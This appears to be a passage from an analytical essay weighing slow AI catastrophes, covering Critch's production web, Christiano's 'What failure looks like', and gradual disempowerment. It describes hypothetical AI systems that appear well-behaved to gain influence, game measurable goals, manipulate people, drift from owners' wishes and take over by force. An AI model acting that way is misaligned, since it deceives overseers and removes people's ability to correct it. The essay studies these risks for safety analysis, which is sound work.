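The acceleration could begin with AI well short of superintelligence. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI matched human experts at AI research, at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such systems might be very bad at diplomacy or farming, so none would be a superintelligence on its own. Together they would count as one only if they acted as a single agent, which copies working on separate projects for different managers might not do.

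*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this point with a model that borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology. Progress amplifies itself when the feedback from each improvement outweighs the growing difficulty of the next one. According to the paper, this "need not occur at any particular level of model capability". A modest AI in a well-organised laboratory could in principle reach this point before a more capable one in a laboratory that lacks chips. The result is theoretical and can't show that any real company is close to that point.

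Superintelligence might not cause the acceleration, but it could follow soon afterwards, which is harder to reconcile with the reply. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions in which AI improves software alone, software and chip design, or software, chip design and chip production. In the classic scenario, AI quickly gets "well past human performance". Chan and colleagues likewise expect an intelligence explosion to produce highly capable or superhuman systems.

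If AI progress speeds up tenfold in eighteen months, the paper's figure, and the pace keeps rising as a constant r above 1 implies, AI makes about four years of progress at today's rate in those eighteen months and the next four years' worth in about eight weeks. This is a rough illustration, not a calculation from the paper. Nobody knows how many years of progress separate an expert-level AI researcher from a superintelligence, but on this path the interval between them would be short. A catastrophe could still start in that interval, for instance if AI made pathogens easier to design before anyone had built defences. The interval could also last much longer if AI became superhuman only in mathematics and computing.

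The reply is better supported if it doesn't assume a century of progress in a decade. In the warning-window model, a harm that doubles every ten years becomes too fast for the response once it speeds up a little more than threefold relative to it. Even without superintelligence, feedback at the strength that Cunningham and colleagues estimate would make algorithms improve about two and a half times as fast as they would without feedback. Whether harm would speed up as much depends on who uses the results. Ordinary firms would probably take years to adopt them, but a criminal or a state preparing for war would have no reason to wait for those firms.

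## The automated economy that no longer needs people

Ordinary firms adopt AI slowly, but adoption can still become widespread if every firm that falls behind loses its customers. In Andrew Critch's production web, a story about where this could lead, automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, stop needing people, and finally use up what people need to live. People die of something like pollution. The rate argument treats pollution as slow and manageable, but in this story it comes from an economy that grows far faster than any in history.

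### How the production web forms

The first story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing software companies use it to build management assistants that analyze a firm's cash flow, workflows and even personal relations among staff, then recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing even the chief executive, and firms that automate less begin to fall behind.

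The most automated firms make deals fastest, and they form a small economy that covers materials, property, construction, utilities and manufacturing by robots that can build almost anything. Together these firms can keep operating without input from anyone else. One of them then adapts the assistant to do engineering, including upgrades to itself. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

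Each company roughly maximises production in its own industry, but its real objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of numbers that early training tuned for good business results. People get plenty of very cheap goods. Because banks are too slow, the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Competition cases are hard to bring because they depend on showing that consumers are worse off, and they plainly aren't. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

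Eventually everyone is certain that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep people happy, so less and less of their activity benefits people. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't, gradually run out until nobody can survive.

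### Why the order of the steps doesn't matter

Like the flash war, the production web is one of Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, which tend to end the same way no matter who carries out each step. He shows this by varying the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and keep the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. Some countries relax these rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to do the same or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

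Every version of this scenario ends the same way because of feedback, which Critch calls a control loop. A firm that automates any job gains an advantage, so its rivals have to automate that job too or shrink, and either way a larger share of the economy runs without people. If firms must automate management, engineering and banking before they can do without humans, they can do so in six orders. All six end with firms that don't need humans, provided each step is profitable regardless of which came before it and no firm reverses one.

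If one company behaves well or closes, another takes its place, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure on companies as well as improve each AI system. He thinks it may even be easier to change the whole structure than to change one participant, just as it can be easier to persuade a group of friends not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one of them not to go with the rest. Competition can also be useful, and he endorses a proposal for a market in which regulators compete to control the risks of AI, because such a market might keep up with the technology.

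However, the swaps he tries are fairly mild. In every version, cheap goods arrive before the shortages, and the companies can defend themselves before people realise what is happening. If farmland began to fail while the companies still relied on human electricians and lorry drivers, the workers could strike and governments could seize the plants. The catastrophe therefore requires the companies to stop needing people before the harm becomes obvious, and competition alone doesn't guarantee that order.

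A commenter on the post also doubted the feedback. The commenter argued that Critch assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, but that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can object. AI has so far spread slowly through American firms, which supports the commenter's argument.

### The two-year version

Critch also describes a much faster version, in which a fictional company launches a digital currency and gives away software that can bargain in ordinary language. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and earn money on their own.

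| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | The company releases the currency and the bargaining software |
| Day 60 | Dozens of DAOs are brokering deals between human businesses |
| Day 90 | Many DAOs can predict human institutions very reliably, and many run their own AI research |
| Day 150 | DAOs have agreements with almost every major company |
| Within 6 months | Construction of mines and fortified factories begins |
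| Months 6 to 12 | Robots build free houses, eventually 100,000 a day, and farms that feed people for free |
| Start of year 2 | A DAO gets every nuclear-armed country to disarm, with armed drones visiting some of the leaders |
| Year 2 | Three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories |

Few people try to stop this. Some DAOs run anonymous news sites that publish true but carefully chosen stories, and homeowners who might object to falling house prices receive free cars and yachts. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the DAOs seem to be doing good. Only well-connected executives and intelligence agencies realize early on how much of the economy the DAOs influence. If they get their first clear warning around day 150, they have about seven months before the nuclear powers disarm.

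The last step of the story assumes a lot, since nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day, so the number of factories grows sixfold daily. If each one covered a square kilometre and none ever stopped, they would cover all the land on Earth in eleven days. In Critch's story, however, the final stage takes months, and each factory shuts down when its local resources run out.

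Critch takes no position on how fast events could move, and argues that the same competition operates at either speed. But the two versions need very different machines. The slow one needs only competent software managers, engineers and robots. In the fast, two-year version, DAOs understand human institutions better than people do within three months, design new industrial machines in about thirty days, and then outmanoeuvre every nuclear power. Critch doesn't call them superintelligent, but they come close. Someone who accepts the rate argument could fairly say that this version supports it.

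### Critch's probabilities

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch calls the slow process "industrial dehumanization" and puts numbers on it. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human work, most likely before the end of 2029. He gave humanity about a 15 per cent chance of surviving it. The other 85 per cent has two parts:

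| | Loss of control over one of the first AGI systems | Industrial dehumanization |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction | 35 per cent | a further 50 per cent |
| Most likely period for losing control | before 2030 (28 of the 35 points) | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) |
| Last deaths in that case | before 2040 | between 2040 and 2050 |

In the second column, people keep control of the early systems and then gradually hand over the economy. They die from pollution, the depletion of resources, armed conflict or all three. Since the 50 points come out of the 65 per cent of futures in which people survive the first danger, Critch was in effect saying that the survivors would have a

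0.50 / 0.65 ≈ 77 per cent

chance of dying out anyway.

He gives no calculation behind the 50 per cent, and his views have changed a lot. In the 2021 discussion he put the chance that competition between cultures would end in extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at most at about 3 per cent. Those categories don't match the later ones exactly, but small differences in definition can't explain such a large change. The later figures are best read as a statement of how worried he is.

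In the 2024 post, Critch also distinguishes a machine economy, which includes mining, construction, manufacturing, utilities and freight, from a human economy of health care, farming, education and entertainment. He expects the machine economy to grow and the human economy to shrink because some people will accept machines replacing humanity, an attitude he calls "successionism". Their reasons include selfishness, short-sightedness, anger at humanity's record, love for an AI partner, and the idea that AI systems are humanity's children. He thinks 1 to 10 per cent of people will go along with it and gain power from the process until they die too.

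From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and perhaps 10 per cent, feel this way. What people tell a colleague is a poor guide to what they would do if their own children were about to die. One reader also pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold the great majority of economic and political power. On this view, the hard part is getting people to agree that extinction is coming and on what would prevent it, and there would be years in which AI could help with both.

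Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve only humans, so that they have the money and political influence to protect their customers. He co-founded a health care company partly for this reason. One reader asked how the law could keep protecting such industries once humans had no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that humans must not lose that power, and that health care is one area where they still have some influence as customers. The remedy therefore has to work early, while the machine economy still seems to be good for people.

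### Pollution in an economy that keeps doubling

Neither post explains how industry would use up the oxygen, and a rough calculation suggests that this is the least likely of the dangers. Burning every known deposit of fossil fuel would use up only a few per cent of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and the carbon dioxide would be a serious problem long before then. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels consumes around 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, using up half would take about 15,000 years and leave the air at sea level as thin in oxygen as it now is at 5,500 metres, higher than any permanent town. If there were enough fuel for consumption to double every year, it would take fourteen years.

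Heat is a nearer limit. Almost all the energy machines use ends up as heat. The world now uses about 19 trillion watts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Using a hundred times as much energy would add nearly 4 watts per square metre, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would.

| Growth in energy use | Time until it is a hundred times as high |
|---|---|
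| 3 per cent a year | 156 years |
| 10 per cent a year | 48 years |
| Doubling every year | under 7 years |

In the first row, governments could take as long to act as they did on leaded petrol and still have decades left. In the last row, even the 22 years between the first warning about CFCs and the end of production in industrial countries would be far too long. The Earth would take some time to warm fully, and solar power would add less heat because it uses sunlight that already reaches the Earth. Companies might also use energy more efficiently or move their factories into space. But the calculation shows how a harm could move from the slow end of the scale to the fast end without any change in its chemistry or physics.

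Chemical plants and power stations take years to build, and that delay protects people. Robots that build more robots would weaken this protection, but some would remain, since mines, transport and electricity supply would still limit growth, and an economy that doubles every year remains hypothetical.

### Why would companies stop serving their owners?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the main objection in the discussion under Critch's post. If a company's AI does what its shareholders want, it can automate everything, trade with other automated companies and still hand over the proceeds. Competition gives companies a reason to produce a lot, but it doesn't determine what they do with the wealth. An aligned AI chief executive would also explain the situation to the board, and if food or oxygen became scarce, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.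 Christiano concluded that the systems in the story are misaligned, because they know they could do much better for their owners and don't care, and that the story is dangerous only to the extent that they are misaligned.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. A nearly perfect system can still go badly wrong if small losses multiply. His example was that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, while 0.9999 to the millionth power is practically zero.

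The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if nobody corrects the losses along the way. How much is lost depends heavily on how often the board checks. Suppose each decision preserves 99.99 per cent of what the owners want, and each board meeting restores whatever has been lost. After a thousand decisions without a meeting, about 90 per cent is left, and after ten thousand, about 37 per cent.

Critch expects boards to check their automated chief executives less and less. At first a board meets with its chief executive regularly, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to go ahead without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, and the board accepts this because its competitors are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can stop alone without falling behind. Critch adds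 that antitrust law makes it harder for companies to agree to stop together.

Christiano was not persuaded. He considers it a standard example of misalignment when a system keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while drifting away from what they really want, or when it takes people's property and doesn't give it back when they ask. Another commenter suggested that the two men disagreed about how much work it takes to check a system. If one team can do the check in a couple of days, a company that skips it has a small problem that it can fix. But if the check takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, nobody really knew how to align it.

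Several readers asked why capable, aligned systems wouldn't arrange a truce. An automated chief executive could see the race coming, propose common limits to its board, and contact other companies whose systems had reached the same conclusion. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought people could ask their aligned AI to design systems that are better at cooperating. Critch expects AI systems to strike deals about simple goals, such as raising production, more easily than about complicated ones, such as protecting human values. He may be right, but a limit on farmland or water use is not very complicated.

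One reader questioned whether companies serve their owners even now. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live, or by destroying another company they also own shares in. This is a good point against Christiano, because a system could follow its instructions perfectly and still harm its owners in the same way. But it would be odd for shareholders to let this continue until it killed them.

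### How quickly would careful owners lose out?

Christiano also argued that even if the owners who care least about people gain on the others, they do so very slowly. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 per cent of their income, while one owner reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy is 10,000 times as large.

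The loss is actually smaller. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, an owner who saves a fraction s when the average is S keeps

G^(s/S − 1)

of their original share after the economy has grown by a factor G. With Christiano's numbers this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 69 per cent. The mistake hurts his own case, since the correct figure makes the erosion even slower than he thought. For the share to fall by half, the owner would have to save about 91.5 per cent.

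But people save far less than 95 per cent. Christiano puts the current global rate at 25 per cent, which gives a very different result.

| Owner saves | Share of the economy left | Own wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 69 per cent of the original | about 6,900 times |
| 91.5 per cent | 50 per cent of the original | about 5,000 times |
| 25 per cent | 0.1 per cent of the original | about 10 times |

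The person in the last row is ten times as rich and has almost no influence. Whether that is dangerous depends on what they need to buy. They live very well if food gets cheaper, but if the price of farmland rises as fast as the economy grows, their money buys a thousandth of the land it used to. Christiano considers whether a habitable environment could become very expensive compared with total output, and finds no version of this plausible. Waste heat is some reason to take it more seriously. An economy that used 10,000 times as much energy as today's, from fuel or reactors, would release more heat than the whole Earth absorbs from the sun. It would have to move off the planet, become far more efficient or stop growing much earlier.

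The formula also assumes that everyone earns the same return. If companies without human oversight earned returns a tenth higher than the rest, the owner who saves 95 per cent would keep about 31 per cent of their share instead of 69. Critch's argument depends on an advantage of this kind. He imagines two countries whose cultures both favour preserving human values, but one has a group devoted only to efficiency. That group makes its country more productive, so the rival country lets a similar group grow. These changes add up to a large one, though each is too small to alarm the leaders.

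Christiano kept asking where the advantage comes from, since people who care about human welfare can invest too. Critch suggested that groups with a single simple goal cooperate more easily, but Christiano didn't see why this would help the companies in the story, which compete with one another. If an American manufacturer gave its discoveries to a Chinese one because both valued production, it would lose money and shrink. The discussion ended without a clear answer. The cost of oversight remains the most likely source of an advantage, and that cost could well change as AI gets better at explaining its decisions.

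Taxes would reduce the effect further. Christiano notes that they usually transfer far more from high savers to low savers than the difference in his example. Companies might move to countries with low taxes, but he expects this to take effect more slowly than armies can seize property. If competition does cause a disaster, he thinks it would most obviously be through war or an unregulated scramble for space, and he thinks treaties deserve more attention than savings rates.

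### Would governments step in?

Carl Shulman, who doubted that leaders would enter the flash war without seeing the danger, raised a similar objection to the production web. He argued that a few governments have enough power to stop it. In the figures he used in 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of over $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. Unless their AI advisers lie to them, he argued, the leaders will know that they will die along with everyone else.

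Shulman therefore expects leaders to behave as they have over nuclear war rather than climate change. Cutting emissions mostly benefits other people, many of them not yet born, while avoiding a nuclear war saves the leaders' own lives. The countries that matter are few enough to negotiate, and rich enough to accept slower growth and still stay ahead of the rest. The one exception he allows is that AI might let tiny firms or countries match the great powers, in technology or weapons, before the great powers can prevent it.

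Critch replies that the change is too gradual to make the leaders negotiate. This is reasonable for the early stages, because automation, like fossil fuels, would be profitable until quite late, whereas nobody profits from a nuclear exchange. In the slow stories, people agree on the danger only when they can no longer switch the machines off.

Shulman still has the better argument about extinction. Several years of failing harvests would frighten any government, and some army could probably still cut a power line by then, unless the machines also controlled the armies. His argument is weaker for a global catastrophe short of extinction. The leaders of a rich country can expect to survive a famine elsewhere, so fear for their own lives gives them little reason to prevent it.

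### Quicker ways to die

A reader of the 2024 post doubted that pollution would kill everyone first, because technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would probably also make it easy to kill everyone with a weapon or by accident. Critch agreed that if everyone is dead by 2035, loss of control over an AI is the more likely cause. But his forecast runs to 2050 and includes deaths in the 2040s that became inevitable in the 2030s. He also counts an automated economy under a rogue AI as part of the first 35 per cent, so that the two risks don't overlap.

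The reader's objection makes Critch's scenario less likely, since people have to survive every faster danger before a slow one can kill them, but it doesn't show that the scenario is impossible. A weapon does harm only if somebody uses it, while pollution is a by-product of work that companies already want to do.

RAND's conclusion that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident also doesn't account for the production web. Unlike RAND's hostile AI, the companies in the production web don't have to hide their factories, because people welcome them. They can keep operating after society collapses because they no longer depend on it, and they don't have to look for survivors, since nobody can live anywhere without water or food. If such an economy could exist, it would meet most of RAND's requirements without anyone intending to kill.

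### Superintelligence, misalignment or neither

The slow version doesn't need a superintelligence. Its companies compete, have separate objectives and never act as one agent. Each could run on software about as good as the professionals it replaced. Together, the companies would count as a superintelligence only in the loose, collective sense that makes the rate argument trivial.

It is harder to say whether misalignment is necessary, and the answer depends on how bad the outcome is. Suppose a thousand companies, each with one owner, can each earn 1 unit of profit by dumping waste that does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over all the owners. An owner gains 1 unit from their own company's dumping and loses only a hundredth of a unit, so an obedient AI system will recommend it. When all the companies dump, each owner gains 1 unit and loses 10, even though every system did what its owner wanted.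 Governments can forbid the dumping, but they have often acted decades late, and in an automated economy the harm would grow faster. A global catastrophe could happen this way without superintelligence or misalignment.

Human extinction would require more than an automated economy that no longer needs people. Nearly all owners would want the factories to stop well before everyone died, and an aligned system would stop them. So either the machines would have to keep running against their owners' wishes, which is misalignment, or the owners whose decisions mattered would have to accept their own deaths, which is why Critch's later version relies on successionists, who want AI to replace humanity. The damage could also become irreversible before anyone understood it, as damage to the ozone layer might have if industry had chosen bromine instead of chlorine.

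The timing depends heavily on robots. Critch expects humans to lose control of the economy between 2030 and 2040. That is compatible with Ajeya Cotra's guess that AI will more likely than not be able to maintain itself without humans within ten years, but not with Timothy B. Lee's median estimate of fifty. On Lee's estimate, governments could take twice as long as they took to end CFC production in industrial countries. On Critch's, they have between four and fourteen years from now, and few of them have started to act.

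## Slow loss of human influence and of social resilience

The rate argument's second premise, that people check slow harms before they become irreversible, assumes that people will be as able to act in year forty as in year one. Several writers on AI think people may become less able to act, so that waiting makes a response harder as well as more urgent. Even fifty years would be of little use if people had lost the power to steer companies and governments by the time they tried to act.

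People could lose control of the institutions that would have to respond to a crisis, or those institutions could stay under human control but become so fragile that a shock brings them down. Either process could take decades, and neither obviously needs a superintelligence.

### Getting what people can measure

In the debate over Critch's production web, Paul Christiano argued that well-aligned AI would look after its owners. Two years earlier, his *What failure looks like* (2019) had described what might happen if nobody solves alignment. Its first half is about goals that are easy to measure.

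Machine learning largely consists of trying many things and doing more of what scores well. Christiano therefore expects it to help most with goals that people can measure over short periods, such as persuading a voter, reducing reported crime or making an investor richer on paper. He expects it to help less with informing the voter, preventing crime or giving the investor real control over resources. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error doesn't work in the same way for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because nobody can quickly score the result.

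For a while, people notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. As society gets more complicated, they hand that job to AI as well, and the AI pursues another measure. Police forces end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, while advisers manipulate investors into believing that their money has made a difference. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Many people are getting richer, so they can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a time when most of them agree that something is. The chance to act on warnings could pass before anyone was sure there was a problem.

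Several readers doubted that AI would make this old problem worse. Tobias Baumann pointed out that organisations already pursue whatever is easy to measure, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue other goals too. Christiano accepted that AI need not be limited to easily measured goals. Donald Hobson imagined a system that cuts reported crime by making the report forms longer. He expected people to notice this soon, and to catch and correct the system many times before it found a trick that nobody noticed. Carl Shulman thought a half-manipulated society would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better AI and undo the damage. If they had lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose almost everything.

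Research on persuasion supports part of Christiano's account. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a study in *Science* of nearly 77,000 people in Britain who discussed political issues with AI models. Extra training in persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. This is close to what Christiano predicted, because the researchers trained for a measurable effect and lost some accuracy. In their 2026 study, AI outperformed professional canvassers at raising real donations, not just at changing stated opinions.

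But AI can also persuade people of true things. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The participants in all these studies had also agreed to talk, whereas most voters can end the conversation. The studies show that AI can change minds on single questions, which is much less than making a whole society unable to see its own problems.

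### Systems that seek influence

The second half of Christiano's post is about AI systems that seek influence. If training happens to produce such a system, it will score well, because a good score leads people to use it, which gives it influence. Testing may not solve the problem, because if developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well-behaved, seeming well-behaved becomes the best way to gain influence.

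For years such systems are useful and polite. Eventually society depends on so much automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, and from then on the systems gain more by causing a breakdown than by behaving well. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off the first failures, which then spread. Christiano notes that people may not act without a clear warning, and that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would provide it.

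Shulman complained that the wording would mislead readers because it refers to "influence" and never mentions robot armies. He argued that every effective army would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems in conflict with humanity would have military force that people couldn't overcome even if they united. The news site Vox had already interpreted the influence as mainly a talent for persuasion. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear about how the story ends. He had focused on the earlier period because once robots are killing people, it is too late to prevent it.

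He also said that the robot takeover might come only about a year after people lost the ability to steer society. So the catastrophe is slow only at first, when most people have little reason for alarm, and anyone who expected the later stages to be as slow would badly overestimate the time left.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked why the most influential systems would cause a breakdown, since they have the most to lose. He compared it to every world leader launching a coup at the same time, which is possible but unlikely unless they can coordinate. Wei Dai replied that many Chinese generals became warlords in the early twentieth century without strong agreement among themselves. Ngo thought that AI systems as powerful as countries could easily coordinate a catastrophe, but that systems as powerful as companies would find it hard. He later lowered his confidence in the scenario because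 it doesn't specify which failures people could recover from.

This half of the story is a weaker counterexample to the rate argument than the first. It doesn't require a single superintelligent agent, but it does require systems that can outwit the people and programs that police them, and Christiano expected AI that dangerous only shortly before an explosion in technology. His median forecast was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

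### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence even if no AI system sought power and every system did the job its user gave it. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the economy, the state and culture also serve people because they can't function without them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this reason is more important. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

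Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to workers. Customers can buy coffee because they earn wages, and farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it because they earn a living from it. If AI does the work, those wages stop, and companies have less reason to make what people want. Employers would have reason to switch to AI, since they can copy software but not an expert, and they pay no minimum wage or payroll tax for it. Students may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

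The decline might come with little warning. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simple model, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. In that model, a government that watched wages would see them rise for years before the collapse.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil income need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. AI could also replace police and soldiers. Even dictators need them today, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. But strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens' wages. Norway, for example, was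 a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and still is.

Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear along with them. If AI systems write, recommend and increasingly read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney got into the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now make unrelated models from other companies behave the same way.

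People might keep a high standard of living while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art reaches more people than ever, though the states around them make most of the big decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

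### How one loss leads to another

The connections that let these institutions correct each other, as when a government regulates companies, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. A sensible remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone from taxes on AI, people have an income again, but they depend on a government that no longer relies on taxing their work.

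A simple model (not from the paper) shows what a shrinking ability to respond does to the response lag. Suppose it takes 30 years of work at today's capacity to stop a harm, and that capacity shrinks continuously at a rate d. After t years, people have done

(1 − e^(−dt)) / d

years' worth of the work.

| Yearly loss of capacity | Time needed to stop the harm |
|---|---|
| None | 30 years |
| 1 per cent | about 36 years |
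| 2 per cent | about 46 years |
| 3 per cent | about 77 years |
| 4 per cent | never |

In the last row, people can only ever do 25 years' worth of work, so they fail even if the harm is centuries away. Delay can also make them fail. At a loss of 2 per cent a year, people who start at once finish in 46 years, but those who wait 30 years never finish.

Nobody knows the real value of d. It could be negative, meaning that capacity would grow, because AI might help officials detect harms, draft laws and negotiate treaties. Critics of the paper have asked why connected institutions that start out working fairly well wouldn't keep each other working well. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the incentives all favor greater reliance on AI, since companies, governments and individuals each gain something from it. That makes a decline plausible but doesn't establish how fast it would be.

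Their remedies include taxing AI revenue to subsidise human work, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more companies and countries gain by evading it. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Would people let it happen?

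Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, doubts that people would lose their influence in this way if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. He thinks people could then ask their AI what was going wrong and how to fix it, and follow its advice. He worries more that a few people will use AI to seize power.

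Another critic found it hard to tell a complete story in which every human loses. The story would have to explain how shareholders lose their purchasing power, although companies today return much of their profit to their owners. If people were starving while the economy built gold statues in honour of AI, a politician could win an election by promising to end the building. The critic thought it much more likely that a few humans would gain extreme wealth and power.

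Defenders of the paper reply that most AI will be deployed by companies and government agencies, not individuals, and will serve the organisation rather than the person nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. An honest AI assistant might even tell a citizen that only a massive reform of government would help, but that its rules don't allow it to help bring one about.

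But British kings lost their power partly through force. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and his son James II lost the throne when he defied Parliament again. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones. If the comparison holds, AI would have to defeat some governments by force before others surrendered, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover than to a gradual loss of human influence.

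The defenders make a stronger point about property. A thief who empties a worker's bank account does serious harm, but the worker can still earn a wage. Someone who lives entirely on dividends or a state pension can starve if a government takes that income away. People who no longer work would therefore depend far more on courts and governments to protect their rights, while those governments would need them less.

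Greenblatt's alternative doesn't support the rate argument much either. Greaves counts the arrival of a lasting world dictatorship as an existential catastrophe, so a small group would cause one if it used AI to take permanent control of the world. The group might need very capable AI to stay in power forever, but the AI could be an obedient tool.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes the sociological objection that accounts of gradual decline include feedback that makes things worse but none that improves them. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have responded to technology in the past. People react to what they think is coming, as when a rumour of bankruptcy leads customers to empty their accounts and the bank then fails. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval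 that people cause because they expect a technological breakthrough, whether or not the breakthrough arrives.

The calls to slow AI development in September 2026 fit this picture, since people made them partly in response to dangers that hadn't yet occurred. Jedlička shows that the future is harder to predict than a smooth decline would be, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win. Strikes have often worked because employers needed the strikers, and automation would take away that kind of power. Jedlička also thinks serious social conflict is possible, and such conflict could itself do great harm.

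### Evidence that people are losing influence

Researchers can't easily test whether a whole society is losing influence, but they can study individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the AI model Claude for cases in which the AI might lead people to believe something false about their situation, adopt values that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Merely taking the AI's advice didn't count as a problem. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over time, and users tended to rate conversations with the potential for these effects more highly than others.

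The ratings may matter more than the frequency. If a company trains its models to please users, and users like conversations that weaken their judgement, the company can unintentionally make the problem worse, much as Christiano feared. But users rate a conversation right after it ends, before anyone knows its effects. The researchers also mostly assessed the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

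*Who's in Charge?* also describes how personal habits could affect the economy. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more productive, they could win business even when their work reflects the AI's values more than the people's. A growing amount of important work would then drift away from what people want, even though a person had approved each piece of it.

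*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a single user mathematically and argues that the dangerous capability is persistence, not intelligence. An AI that can only give advice gains power over events as its user stops checking what it says. To use invented numbers, suppose a user checks every answer at first, and each good answer makes them 1 per cent less likely to check the next. After 100 answers they check about 37 per cent, and after 300 about 5 per cent. A test with new users would show that no single answer could do much harm, but the result would be out of date within months because users would by then be checking less.

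That conclusion matters for the rate argument, because a mediocre adviser could gain influence this way if it was usually right. But people also stop checking calculators and train timetables, and this rarely hurts them. Not checking becomes dangerous if the adviser is wrong in an important case, or if its advice serves someone else's interests.

Similar habits may be harder to detect in armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over weapons could decrease so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. It says that even in this fairly narrow field, researchers still need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. Once they agree on what to measure, they may be able to detect it by tracking human control over many years.

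The larger economic and political links have little evidence behind them so far. Only about a fifth of American firms use AI, so most of the economy still depends on human work, and no government gets most of its revenue from taxing AI. We would expect this whether the theory is wrong or the process has barely started.

### When society can't absorb a shock

People could keep control of their governments and still be unable to cope with a disaster. Kasirzadeh uses her hypothesis of accumulative risk to explain how AI could cause this. She rejects Ord's requirement that an existential catastrophe be a single decisive event, and she draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another.

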